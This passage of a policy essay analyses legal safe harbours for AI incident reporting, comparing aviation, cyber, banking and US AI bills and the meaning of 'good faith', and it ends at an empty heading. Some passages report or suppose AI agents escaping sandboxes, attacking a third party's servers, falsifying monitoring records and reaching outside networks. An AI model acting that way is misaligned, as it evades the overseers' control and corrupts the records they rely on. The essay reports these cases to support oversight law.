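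The number of reports shows that people in aviation trust the arrangement, but NASA warns that voluntary reports cannot measure how often a type of event occurs.

The EU's aviation law, Regulation 376/2014, requires pilots, engineers, controllers and others to report listed safety events within 72 hours, and protects those who do. Reports usually go to the employer, which then has 72 hours to pass them to the authority. Officials may not use the reports to assign blame or liability. Subject to national criminal law, member states must not start proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent violations that they learn about only because someone reported them. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report. The regulation gives the same protection to voluntary reports of other hazards.

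Denmark tried this combination first. In 2001 it made reporting by air traffic controllers compulsory, confidential and free of punishment. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the following year, up from 15 the year before. Denmark introduced the protection and the penalty for not reporting at the same time, so their effects can't be separated using these figures. The Danish case still counts against the argument that a legal duty makes protection pointless, because the drafters of an unusually successful duty thought it needed both protection and a penalty.

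The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) offers the fullest protection among AI proposals. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June. It would require the developers of models that the Commerce Department designates to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a listed event had occurred. The list includes attempts by a model to evade oversight, credible attempts to steal model weights, and the discovery of dangerous capabilities.

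It also includes some near misses. A developer would have to report a serious event that was reasonably likely to happen and that only luck, a third party or a user's lack of skill prevented. This clause requires no report if the developer's own safeguards stopped the event. The safe harbour covers reports "submitted under this section", so it might not protect a developer that voluntarily reported such an event.

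That uncertainty could also deter a developer from reporting an event when it can't tell whether the law requires a report. CIRCIA, the US cyber incident reporting law, avoids the problem by giving voluntary reports the same protection as mandatory ones. An AI law should do the same, or at least protect reports that turn out not to have been required.

The drafter must also name the recipient of the report, because companies may soon send reports to private bodies. In August 2026, more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for incidents involving AI agents. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would file a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary factual account within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days. They would also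 report certain near misses.

An Nvidia executive told Axios that the exchange is modelled on NASA's system, but it has no formal safe harbour. A private alliance could not offer one that binds courts or regulators. The alliance is relying on security companies' habit of sharing threat information with each other. Another Nvidia executive reported "very little pushback", though the proposal was still open for comment and members had not yet had to disclose anything embarrassing. A developer that sent the exchange the same report could also weaken its protection under a statutory safe harbour, unless the statute covered copies.

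Outside researchers need separate protection against legal action by developers. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) argues that many researchers do not report the flaws they find, partly because they lack legal protection. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) describes a contractual solution. Companies that adopt HackerOne's terms promise not to sue researchers who test their AI systems in good faith, and to support those researchers if someone else sues them. But a company can promise this only for systems it owns or controls, and the promise does not bind prosecutors.

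### Which consequences to bar

The weakest protection is a statement that a report is not an admission. Under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, a medical device manufacturer's report is not necessarily an admission that its device caused the injury, and the manufacturer may deny that it is one. This helps a manufacturer that must report a death before it knows the cause. The rule doesn't keep the report out of court, where a plaintiff may offer it to show that the manufacturer knew of a problem.

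Hospitals that use the devices get stronger protection. Under a federal statute, private parties cannot use a hospital's mandatory device report in a civil lawsuit unless the hospital knew that it contained false information. This protection has not produced full reporting. When the FDA inspected 17 hospitals starting in December 2015, it found that some had failed to report deaths or serious injuries. It also found that staff often did not know about the duty to report, and legal protection cannot encourage people to report if they don't know they have something to report.

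CIRCIA goes further and combines several protections for companies that report cyber incidents to CISA:

- Evidence. No one may use the report in court or before a regulator, or demand it in discovery. The same applies to drafts and other documents that a company creates solely to prepare it.
- Enforcement. Federal, state and local authorities may not regulate or penalise the company on the basis of information they obtained solely through the report. A regulator escapes this bar if it expressly lets companies meet its own reporting rule by filing with CISA.
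- Private suits. No one may sue a company for having submitted a report, but people can still sue over the incident itself.
- Publicity and privilege. Reports are exempt from freedom of information laws, and filing one does not waive legal privilege.

The privilege clause matters because most federal appeals courts hold that a company loses privilege against everyone when it gives a privileged document to one agency. Without the clause, lawyers would tell the company to leave its best analysis out of the report.

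CIRCIA has no results yet because its reporting duty has not taken effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed the law, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is due to expire this month, has a track record but covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", such as the address of a malicious server or a way to block it. Companies that share these under the Act's terms, after removing irrelevant personal information, are protected from lawsuits over the sharing. The government cannot release the information or use it to penalise their lawful activities. The Cato Institute notes that the Act also shields companies from antitrust enforcement when they collaborate on security. The Act would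 not clearly protect a developer's explanation of why its own controls failed.

Sharing can collapse even with these protections. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the government's automated exchange fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The legal protection did not change in that period. The number fell partly because an important federal contributor stopped taking part over security concerns.

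Unlike the other protections, a bar on publication withholds information that other developers may need about what went wrong. The drafter can keep the report confidential and still have the authority publish lessons from it. NASA publishes its aviation reports in anonymised form. Readers could often guess which AI developer was involved even from an anonymised report, so an AI authority might have to publish causes and repairs separately from dates and descriptions.

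### Conditions and exclusions

Each condition makes protection less certain when a company is deciding whether to report. The FAA sets few conditions for waiving a sanction, and most are easy to check. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence. The FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years, and the person must have reported within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known of it.

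A separate FAA programme covers airlines and other companies, and is a closer parallel for AI developers. A company must disclose an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stop the violation immediately, and plan a lasting fix that satisfies the agency. In return, the FAA normally closes the case without a civil penalty.

A regulator can reasonably make a lower penalty conditional on repair, because it can confirm the repair before closing the case. Repair is a poor condition for use protection, because a developer reporting that a model tends to deceive its operators cannot yet know whether it will be able to fix the problem. The developer will be less frank if failing to fix it would let any litigant use the report. Requiring a complete report has the same drawback, since early reports are always incomplete. Use protection should therefore begin when the company files, while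 penalty relief can depend on what the company does next.

It is harder to decide whether a safe harbour should cover a missed deadline. Under CIRCIA, a company that does not report can receive a request for information and then a subpoena. CISA may pass what it learns from the subpoena to prosecutors and regulators, who may use it against the company. A company that reports late, but before CISA requests information, keeps its protection, so it has a reason to report even after the deadline.

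Exclusions should be narrow enough that the safe harbour still covers the important incidents. The FAA's exclusion of accidents suits aviation, because independent investigators examine crashes anyway. AI has no such body, so the same exclusion would leave most of the reports that state laws require outside the safe harbour, as would the EPA's exclusion of serious harm. It would also make the excluded reports dangerous to file. In aviation, NASA passes accounts of accidents and crimes to the authorities without anonymising them.

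The EU's aviation regulation instead excludes conduct based on how blameworthy it was. It removes protection for wilful misconduct, or for a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. Under this test, the developer in the example would probably keep its protection if the engineer had forgotten to switch the control back on, but might lose it if a manager had ignored repeated warnings. The test is fairer than one based on harm, but its results are harder to predict, so it suits penalty relief better than use protection.

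A statute should always let officials act on a report to prevent further harm. The Moran bill does this by still letting them use the information to respond to risks to national security or public safety.

### Who has to prove what

Whoever has the evidence should have to produce it. A pilot who wants the FAA's waiver must prove that they filed the report on time. NASA stamps the date on the slip that carries the pilot's name and returns it as proof. An AI authority could issue a dated electronic receipt.

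Proving where other evidence came from is harder. *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) requires prosecutors to show that their evidence against a witness compelled to testify under immunity came from a wholly independent source. The Moran bill preserves liability based on information "obtained independently of the report", but does not specify who must prove independence. A developer with that burden would have to know how an investigator found each document, while a private plaintiff who had never seen the report would have to prove that none of their evidence came from it. An AI statute could presume that plaintiffs without access to the report obtained their evidence independently, and require regulators to keep a record of what they knew before opening it.

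Whoever claims that an exclusion applies should have to prove it, because a company cannot easily show that it did not lie, while an enforcer with access to the logs may be able to show that it did.

### How the AI laws and bills compare

| Text | Confidentiality | Bar on use against the developer | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Officials must respect confidentiality | None; the Commission says that a report is no admission | In force for general-purpose models |
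| California SB 53 | Exempt from public records law | None | In force |
| Illinois SB 315 | Exempt from public records law | None | Begins on 1 January 2027 |
| Moran bill | Exempt from federal, state and local disclosure laws | In court and in enforcement, except to enforce the reporting duty | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Access only for federal staff who need to know, and for state attorneys general who opt in | None in the reporting section | Not passed; a sponsor is rewriting it |

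California exempts reports from public records requests. It also directs its Office of Emergency Services to let only staff with a specific need to know see reports about a developer's internal use of its models, according to the statutory text that Counsel Stack publishes. Neither California nor Illinois reduces the penalty for a violation that a report reveals.

The EU's position is similar, but the reports contain more. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) calls the Code of Practice's commitment on serious incidents the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting, and finds that the goal of incident reporting remains undefined. A report detailed enough to let engineers reproduce an incident may also be good evidence in a liability case. The EU therefore demands the kind of report that most needs use protection, but it doesn't provide that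 protection.

The Moran bill borrows much of CIRCIA's structure, including the protection for documents created for the "sole purpose" of reporting. An internal investigation that engineers also used to repair the model would not qualify. The bill's protections do not depend on reporting on time or making repairs, so a late report would be as safe from private plaintiffs as a prompt one, though the Commerce Department could fine the developer up to $2 million for each day of delay.

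The bill's enforcement clause is broader than it needs to be because it bars any government from using the information "to regulate" the developer, as well as to penalise it. A developer could argue that this prevents Commerce from imposing a new safety requirement on it in response to what its own report revealed. Commerce would answer that the public safety exception allows the requirement. The 2015 Act settles a similar question by letting threat information inform certain cybersecurity regulations, and an AI statute could copy that exception.

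Confidentiality under the Moran bill would also depend on Congress. The Commerce Secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee heads within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days of receiving any supplemental report. The bill would require agencies that receive information from Commerce to respect the restrictions on its use, but it sets no equivalent rule for members of Congress.

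LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) showed that, as of July, the bill had been referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and had not been amended. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Newer federal texts focus more on the duty to report than on protecting the developers that do. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a report within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident had occurred. Its definition of such an incident includes any loss of control of a model, even without injury, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. State attorneys general who opted in would receive the reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer would therefore be sending its report to many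 officials who could sue it.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting. The bill's Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announces a separate proposal, the SAFE AI Act, with mandatory incident reporting, civil penalties and due process. The announcement does not mention protection for reports.

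Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill's duties to report major incidents to the Commerce Department and to protect whistleblowers. Registered outside evaluators would also have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. Evaluators could give an enforcer evidence that did not come from the developer's report, so limits on using that report against the developer would hinder public enforcement less.

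Other bills would increase the risk of private lawsuits. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two more bills that would make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents. If Congress passed one of these bills along with a reporting duty, candid reports would be riskier to file, and the case for use protection would be stronger.

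The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would give developers immunity for the conduct itself. Under the U.S. Senate text, a developer can qualify for immunity from civil liability for certain errors by its AI product by publishing how the system works. The immunity excludes recklessness and misconduct, according to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*. The bill covers AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, on the theory that the professional remains responsible. When an AI agent attacks a stranger's server, there may be no such professional to pay for the damage.

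*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes targeted safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing that avoid a "liability gap" and protect auditors only if they follow established best practices. A safe harbour for developers' reports needs the same limit, so that it does not leave an injured person with nobody to sue.

### What victims could lose

Lawyers for injured people object that a safe harbour takes away their best evidence. Its defenders reply that without protection, a company might never write the report, or its lawyers would remove anything useful from it. The US Federal Rules of Evidence already make a similar trade-off. A plaintiff cannot use repairs that a company made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent, because companies might otherwise put off the repairs.

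The reply is only partly convincing. A retailer may be entitled to the developer's original logs but unable to understand them without the root cause analysis in the report. It may also not know whose agent attacked it. OpenAI took several days to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and a victim without OpenAI's records would have found that harder. If the developer's only disclosure is a confidential report, use protection could in practice amount to immunity.

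Two further duties would make the bargain fairer. The developer should have to send victims a notice, which they can use in court, saying what happened and which system was involved. It should also have to preserve the original records. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the EU's six-month minimum retention period may end before anyone notices that an agent has been slowly compromised. They recommend collecting message histories, execution logs and details of connected systems. The SAFE proposal already includes notifying affected organisations and preserving evidence, so its industry backers evidently think the duties are workable.

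### Reporting to gain immunity

A company could also report to protect itself from an investigation it already expects. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA, through the voluntary disclosure programme for companies, that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks. The FAA's chief maintenance inspector for the airline accepted the disclosure, and Southwest kept flying uninspected aircraft for several days, on more than 1,400 flights. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty the next year, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

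That case is a reason not to grant relief for violations that continue after the report, and not to let one official who works closely with a company decide whether it qualifies. It is a weaker reason to reject use protection, which would not have prevented a penalty based on flight records.

If use protection covered all information in a report, a company could attach its most damaging emails and then claim that nobody could use them. Under CIRCIA and the Moran bill, emails that already existed are not documents created solely for the report, so private plaintiffs can still demand the originals. The Moran bill's separate bar on government use covers all "information submitted", so a company could more plausibly argue that the government cannot use the originals. A drafter can prevent this by stating that attaching a record to a report does not protect the original. Companies would then also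 have less reason to report trivial events to gain protection.

### Employees whom the safe harbour leaves out

A safe harbour that protects only the company may leave its staff exposed. The Moran bill bars the use of a report in cases "against the covered model developer that submitted the report". On that wording, a prosecutor or plaintiff could still use the report against an engineer who switched off an access control, and the company might gain by blaming the engineer in it. The bill also has no whistleblower clause.

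California's law protects whistleblowers, but *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticises the law's definition of a covered employee. The definition covers only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors, consultants and outside auditors, as well as employees in other roles who happen to see a problem.

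The engineers who supply the facts will be guarded about what they write if only their employer has protection, so a safe harbour should not leave employees to employment law. The EU's aviation regulation protects both the people who report and the people mentioned in reports, including from their own employers. An AI safe harbour could do the same without protecting deliberate wrongdoing. It should also treat an employee's evidence as independent of the company's report, or a company could silence a witness by reporting first.

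### An illustrative clause

The wording below protects the report, reduces the penalty for the violation, and leaves liability to victims in place. The 60% reduction comes from the earlier worked example, in which a $500,000 fine had to fall to $200,000 for reporting to cost no more than not reporting. To set its own reduction, a legislature would need to estimate the chance of discovery.

| Wording | Choice |
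|---|---|
| "This section protects a developer's report to the Authority about an AI incident or near miss, whether or not the law required it. It also protects copies, and drafts written only to prepare the report." | Protected act: mandatory, voluntary and near-miss reports |
| "No one may use a protected report as evidence against the developer, or against anyone who helped to prepare it or whom it names." | Evidence: use protection for the company and its staff |
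| "The developer remains liable for the incident. Anyone may prove a claim with other evidence, including original records attached to the report and evidence found because of it." | Conduct: no immunity, and no bar on derivative use |
| "If the developer reports on time, stops the violation at once and repairs its cause by a date agreed with the Authority, the enforcer must reduce the penalty for that violation by 60%." | Penalty: a fixed reduction that depends on timing and repair |
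| "Filing a report waives no legal privilege. The Authority must keep the report confidential and publish its lessons each year without naming the developer." | Privilege and publicity: both protected, but the lessons become public |
| "The developer must promptly tell those harmed what happened and which system was involved, and must keep the original records until the time for bringing claims has ended. This section does not protect that notice." | Victims: separate notice and evidence |
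| "This section does not protect a report that the developer knows to be false, or a developer that intended the harm. The Authority may use any report to prevent harm or to enforce the duty to report." | Exclusions: lies and intended harm, but not serious accidents |
| "No employer may punish an employee, contractor or auditor for contributing to a report or for giving evidence about an incident. Such evidence is independent of the report." | Staff: protection from employers, and freedom to testify |
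| "The developer must prove that it reported on time and made the repair. Anyone who alleges a knowing falsehood or intended harm must prove it." | Burden of proof: on the side with the evidence or the accusation |

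## Defining good faith, and whether a vague standard settles disputes

The illustrative clause denies protection to a developer that lies, but not to one that is careless. Legislators who also want to exclude careless developers usually require "good faith". Lawyers use that phrase for two different tests, and a developer can pass one and fail the other. The choice of test matters most when a developer decides that it has nothing to report. A safe harbour for reports doesn't apply then, so the developer's only defence may be that it made an honest mistake.

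### Honest belief and reasonable belief

*Subjective good faith* means honest belief. A developer has it if the people who made the decision believed they were right, even if the belief was foolish. *Objective good faith* means belief that is both honest and reasonable, so a court also considers what a competent developer would have concluded. The EU's AI Office used the phrase more loosely when, for a year, it treated signatories of the Code of Practice as acting in good faith regardless of what they believed.

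Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment at a large developer in California. An engineer spends an afternoon investigating and writes a half-page memo concluding that the event was not a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and the agent was under evaluation at the time. The engineer and the manager who approves the memo both believe this, but neither has opened the agent's logs. Four months later an auditor reads them. The developer should have reported the event, because the agent had falsified its monitoring records during a test that had nothing to do with deception, and in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

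The developer passes the subjective test unless the enforcer can show that someone at the company knew better, perhaps from a colleague's message mentioning the falsified records. The developer benefits from not having read the logs, so the test gives companies a reason not to look. American courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, but the enforcer has to prove that it was deliberate. Under the objective test, the unread logs count against the developer, because a competent developer would have checked them before ruling out deception.

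| What the developer did | Subjective test | Objective test |
|---|---|---|
| Read the logs, consulted an outside expert and still reached the wrong conclusion | Passes | Probably passes |
| Wrote the half-page memo without reading the logs, and believed it | Passes | Probably fails |
| Wrote the same memo to justify silence, while suspecting deception | Fails only if the enforcer can prove the suspicion | Probably fails, even without that proof |

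An outsider cannot tell a lazy memo from a dishonest one, which is a good reason for an enforcer to prefer the objective test. Developers can reply that nobody has yet established what a competent company does after an agent escapes. The practices that federal agencies published in October 2026 may become a benchmark, but they are new and voluntary. A judge who knows how the incident ended may also find it hard to imagine how it looked at the start.

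Careful readers already disagree about the legal point in the memo. The statute's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception, but KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that it covers OpenAI's hacking test, and Mission Local implies the same. A developer that made this mistake could cite the article, and the state officials who judged the attack to be below the threshold, as evidence that its reading was reasonable.

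Some tests are harder to classify. KQED also describes a test in which a researcher dared an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a message. The model did so, then built a route to the wider internet. If it had hidden that extra step from its developer, two competent lawyers could disagree about whether the test was designed to elicit the deception, and an objective standard would not settle their disagreement.

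### What SB 53's good-faith clause covers

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions, so this is the objective test.

The exception applies only to section 22757.12(e)'s ban on materially false or misleading statements. The ban covers any frontier developer's statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large frontier developers, it also covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their published safety frameworks.

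The duty to report incidents is in the next section of the statute, 22757.13, and has no such exception. The penalty section makes a large frontier developer liable if it fails to report an incident as required, and it has no such exception either. The developer in the example therefore can't rely on the exception. It could ask for a small penalty, because the amount depends on the severity of the violation, but the statute leaves open whether an honest mistake is less severe than a deliberate one.

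The ban on false statements isn't limited to published documents, so it could also apply to an incident report that wrongly plays down a catastrophic risk. If it does, the good-faith exception would protect a developer that investigates carefully but misjudges the risk in its report, but not one that investigates just as carefully and files nothing because it wrongly concludes that the event is below the threshold.

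Honest belief might still help the second developer by delaying the start of the reporting deadline. California's 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", and the developer could argue that it can't discover an incident it sincerely believes did not happen. The Attorney General could reply that the developer discovered the event on the first day and merely misclassified it. As far as the public record shows, no court has decided which reading is correct.

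New York and Illinois leave less room for the first argument, because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start their 72-hour deadlines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's deadline can also start when the developer determines that one has occurred. In both states, a developer that has the facts can't delay the deadline by drawing an unreasonable conclusion from them. But the developer in the example never opened the logs, so it could argue that it didn't know what they contained. To remove that argument, a legislature would have to treat developers as knowing the facts they should have found.

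An analysis by the California Assembly lists the good-faith exception among the amendments that narrowed SB 53. Other amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some types of incident to cases that cause harm.

New York's amendments made its law stricter on this point. The original RAISE Act only banned developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements in the documents it required, according to the National Law Review. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* says the amended version allows statements about catastrophic risk that are reasonable and in good faith. The amended version therefore prohibits careless but honest falsehoods about catastrophic risk, which the original allowed.

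Neither state's exception addresses a concern that Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) raised about the original New York law. A developer with 72 hours to report may have to file before it understands the incident, and the firm found no safe harbour for a preliminary report that later proved wrong.

SB 53 sets different tests for employees depending on where they report a concern. A covered employee who goes to the Attorney General needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities are dangerous or break the law. One who uses the company's anonymous internal channel only has to believe this "in good faith". An employee with a hunch can therefore raise it internally before having enough evidence to go to the Attorney General. The contrast also suggests that "good faith" alone means honest belief in this statute, since the drafters required reasonableness where they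 wanted it.

### When a standard costs less than a rule

"Good faith" is a standard rather than a rule. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as when they set a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, whereas a court or enforcer decides what a standard requires afterwards, as when it judges whether a driver's speed was excessive.

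Rules usually take more effort to write, because lawmakers have to study the cases beforehand. Standards usually take more effort to use, because each person has to work out what the law requires, often with a lawyer, and each court has to do so again. Rules therefore tend to take less effort overall when similar cases are common, and standards tend to take less when cases are rare and varied.

For example, suppose a detailed rule on which agent escapes are reportable would cost $2 million to write, and a general standard would cost $200,000. For each doubtful event, a developer spends $10,000 on advice under the rule and $40,000 under the standard. One doubtful event in 20 goes to court, where applying the standard costs $600,000 more than applying the rule, or an average of $30,000 more per doubtful event. The standard therefore costs $60,000 more per doubtful event, and the rule is cheaper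 overall after 30 of them. AI companies disclosed about 30 unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, although not all of them would have raised doubt about whether they were reportable.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. A standard gives them less guidance because a court may settle its content only after they have acted.

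Kaplow's later summary, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), distinguishes when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. A rule can be very detailed, with separate deadlines for a dozen kinds of incident. If a rule fits AI incidents badly, the solution may be a more detailed rule rather than a standard.

A standard usually becomes clearer as courts apply it. AI has few large developers, so serious disputes over a standard should be rare. That may keep litigation costs low, but it would also give courts few chances to clarify the standard. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and companies often settle such cases. Lawyers in 2036 may know little more than they do now about what is reasonable when an AI agent escapes.

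### Twenty-two years of argument over bank reports

US banks must report transactions they suspect involve crime. In 1992 Congress protected them from civil liability for these reports, according to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes agency. Money Laundering Watch's *Just How Safe Is the SAR Safe Harbor Provision* (2018) quotes the protection as covering disclosure of "any possible violation of law or regulation". The provision doesn't mention good faith, and that omission led to a long argument about whether good faith is required.

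In *Lopez v. First Union* (1997), the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which includes Florida, read the requirement into the law, holding that a bank is protected only if it has a good-faith suspicion that someone may have broken the law. In one of the two customers' cases the court decided together, a bank had given federal agents access to about 1,100 accounts. The decision left banks unsure how safe they were, and Comisky (1999) asked in the subtitle of *Statutory Immunity for Suspicious Activity Reporting* whether their protection was "real or imaginary".

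The Second Circuit, which includes New York, disagreed in *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999). An employee who had resigned at the bank's request sued the bank for defamation over a report he believed it had filed about him. The court held that the protection did not depend on good faith. According to Burns White (2016), the bank was immune even if it had filed the report "in an excess of caution".

In *Stoutt v. Banco Popular* (2003), a bank reported a businessman for writing a cheque on an account without enough money in it. He claimed that the bank had agreed to such cheques. Federal prosecutors indicted him, but the charges were later dropped, and in 1997 he sued for malicious prosecution, unlawful arrest and defamation. The First Circuit agreed with the New York court and held the bank immune.

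Because of this disagreement, litigants had reason to contest which court's law applied. In *AER Advisors Inc. v. Fidelity Brokerage Services, LLC* (2019), investors claimed that a brokerage had falsely reported them for manipulating a company's share price. They sued in Florida, but a judge moved the case to Massachusetts. According to Justia's summary of the case, the investors argued that the Florida precedent, which required good faith, should still apply after the move. The First Circuit rejected the argument and upheld the brokerage's immunity under its own rule, which did not require good faith.

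Legislative history supports the First Circuit. Money Laundering Watch's *First Circuit Confirms Broad Civil Immunity for Filing a SAR* (2019) notes that an earlier draft required good faith but the final version left the requirement out. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade body, argued in its brief *AER Advisors v. Fidelity Brokerage Services* (2018) that any limit on the protection would leave firms facing punishment from regulators if they miss a report and lawsuits from customers if they file one. In the customers' favour, the First Circuit itself acknowledged in its 2003 decision that some plaintiffs may have no civil remedy without a good-faith requirement, according to a later Kentucky ruling quoted in Go Syfert's *Stoutt v. Banco Popular de Puerto Rico* (2003).

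The bank cases are weaker evidence against vague standards than their length suggests, because the courts disagreed mainly about whether the law required good faith at all. Congress could have settled that in one sentence, but it left the question open when it amended the provision in 2001. Banks also report on other people, who may sue them for it, whereas an AI developer reports on itself. The lesson for drafters is to state whether the protection depends on good faith and, if it does, which kind.

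### Two regulators that replaced vague words

The US health department replaced the vague standard in its 2009 rule on data breaches because organisations were applying it inconsistently. The rule required a hospital to notify patients of a breach only if it posed a "significant risk of financial, reputational, or other harm" to them. The hospital judged that risk itself and had an obvious incentive to find it low.

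Most of the people who commented on this test supported it. The department nevertheless concluded that some organisations had set a higher bar for notification than it intended, and that the test was too subjective to produce consistent results. In January 2013 it reversed the starting point. A hospital must now presume that any improper use or disclosure of health records is a reportable breach, unless it can demonstrate a low probability that someone has compromised the information. Its assessment must consider at least four factors:

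- what information was involved, and how easily someone could identify the patients from it;
- who used or received it;
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it;
- how far the hospital has reduced the risk.

"Low probability" is still a standard, and the department did not attach a number to it. But the four factors focus on what happened to the data, which a hospital can investigate, rather than on how a patient might suffer. The hospital must also document its assessment and bears the burden of proof. The developer with the half-page memo would lose under a rule like this, whatever its staff believed, because it never checked the logs.

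An AI law could make the same change. It could replace the test of whether an incident demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is a matter of opinion, with tests that are usually factual, such as whether an agent altered its logs, obtained credentials nobody had given it, or reached an outside network.

The Department of Transportation put a number on the vague phrase "reasonable time" before anyone could dispute its meaning. Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000, after tyre failures on Ford vehicles caused many deaths. The Act allows up to 15 years in prison for deliberately misleading the vehicle safety regulator about a defect that has killed or seriously injured someone. To encourage people to correct the record, Congress added a safe harbour from this penalty for a person who did not know, at the time of the violation, that it would result in an accident causing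 death or serious injury, and who corrects the false or missing report within a "reasonable time".

Congress gave the department 90 days to define that phrase, and the department's regulation defined it as 30 days. The period runs from the date of the false report, or from the due date of a missing one. The regulator has to receive the correction by then, so mailing it on the last day isn't enough. The regulation also specifies what the correction must contain, including a signed and dated list of each earlier failure.

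A fixed period is certain but can be unfair. If new managers discover a deliberate falsehood on the 31st day and correct it that afternoon, the company is too late. The regulation also did not clarify the other condition, which still depends on proof of what the person knew.

The TREAD safe harbour seems to have caused little litigation, but prosecutors have had little occasion to test it. In the largest later cases over concealed vehicle defects, they used other laws, charging Toyota with wire fraud in 2014 and General Motors with wire fraud and concealment in 2015. Disputes may therefore be rare partly because few people have needed the safe harbour, and partly because its 30-day limit is clear.

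### An open standard that has caused little trouble

Those three cases could give too negative a picture, because courts and regulators leave the most records where a standard has caused problems. The American laws on reporting child abuse are a fairer test. Every state requires some professionals, such as doctors and teachers, to report suspected abuse, and most states can punish those who don't. To receive certain federal grants, a state must also protect people who report in good faith.

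Child protection agencies receive more than four million referrals a year. Parents sometimes sue the people who reported them, but the lawsuits are few compared with the number of referrals, and judges usually dismiss them early. One reason is that many laws presume good faith. New York, for example, presumes it for professionals who report in the course of their duties, unless wilful misconduct or gross negligence caused the harm. A parent therefore needs evidence of misconduct, not just an allegation of bad faith, to take a teacher to trial.

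California law leaves less room for dispute. It protects professionals who are legally required to report even if the report is false, but people who report voluntarily lose protection if they knew the report was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The legislature thus answered the question that divided the courts in the bank cases. A drafter could justify similarly strong protection for mandatory AI reports because the people making them also have no choice about reporting.

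The comparison is imperfect because many parents can't afford a lawsuit and agencies usually keep the reporter's name confidential, while a company that an AI agent has attacked may have the money and lawyers to sue. Agencies also screen out about half of the referrals without a full investigation, which may be a sign that generous protection encourages defensive reporting. Even so, millions of people act on this standard every year without waiting for a court to define good faith.

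### The case for leaving the words open

Open wording can cover incidents that nobody foresaw. Within a year of California's law, state officials decided that the Hugging Face attack did not fit any of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. A duty to report any serious loss of control would probably have covered the attack, but developers would have had to decide what counts as serious.

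Lawmakers can also keep a rule up to date, but SB 53 shows that the updating can be incomplete. A spokesperson for California's governor told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats". Starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the statute's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year. The review doesn't have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the attack.

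Detailed rules are also easier to game. SB 53's exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception gives developers a reason to describe every test that way. A developer could add a line about deception to the plan for a hacking test and then treat any deception as expected. Someone applying a general standard could consider the test's actual purpose, however the developer described it.

A similar argument supports vague conditions for relief. If a safe harbour lists everything a company must do, the company can do only that. Under a reasonableness standard, it has to consider what else a careful developer would do.

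### The case against

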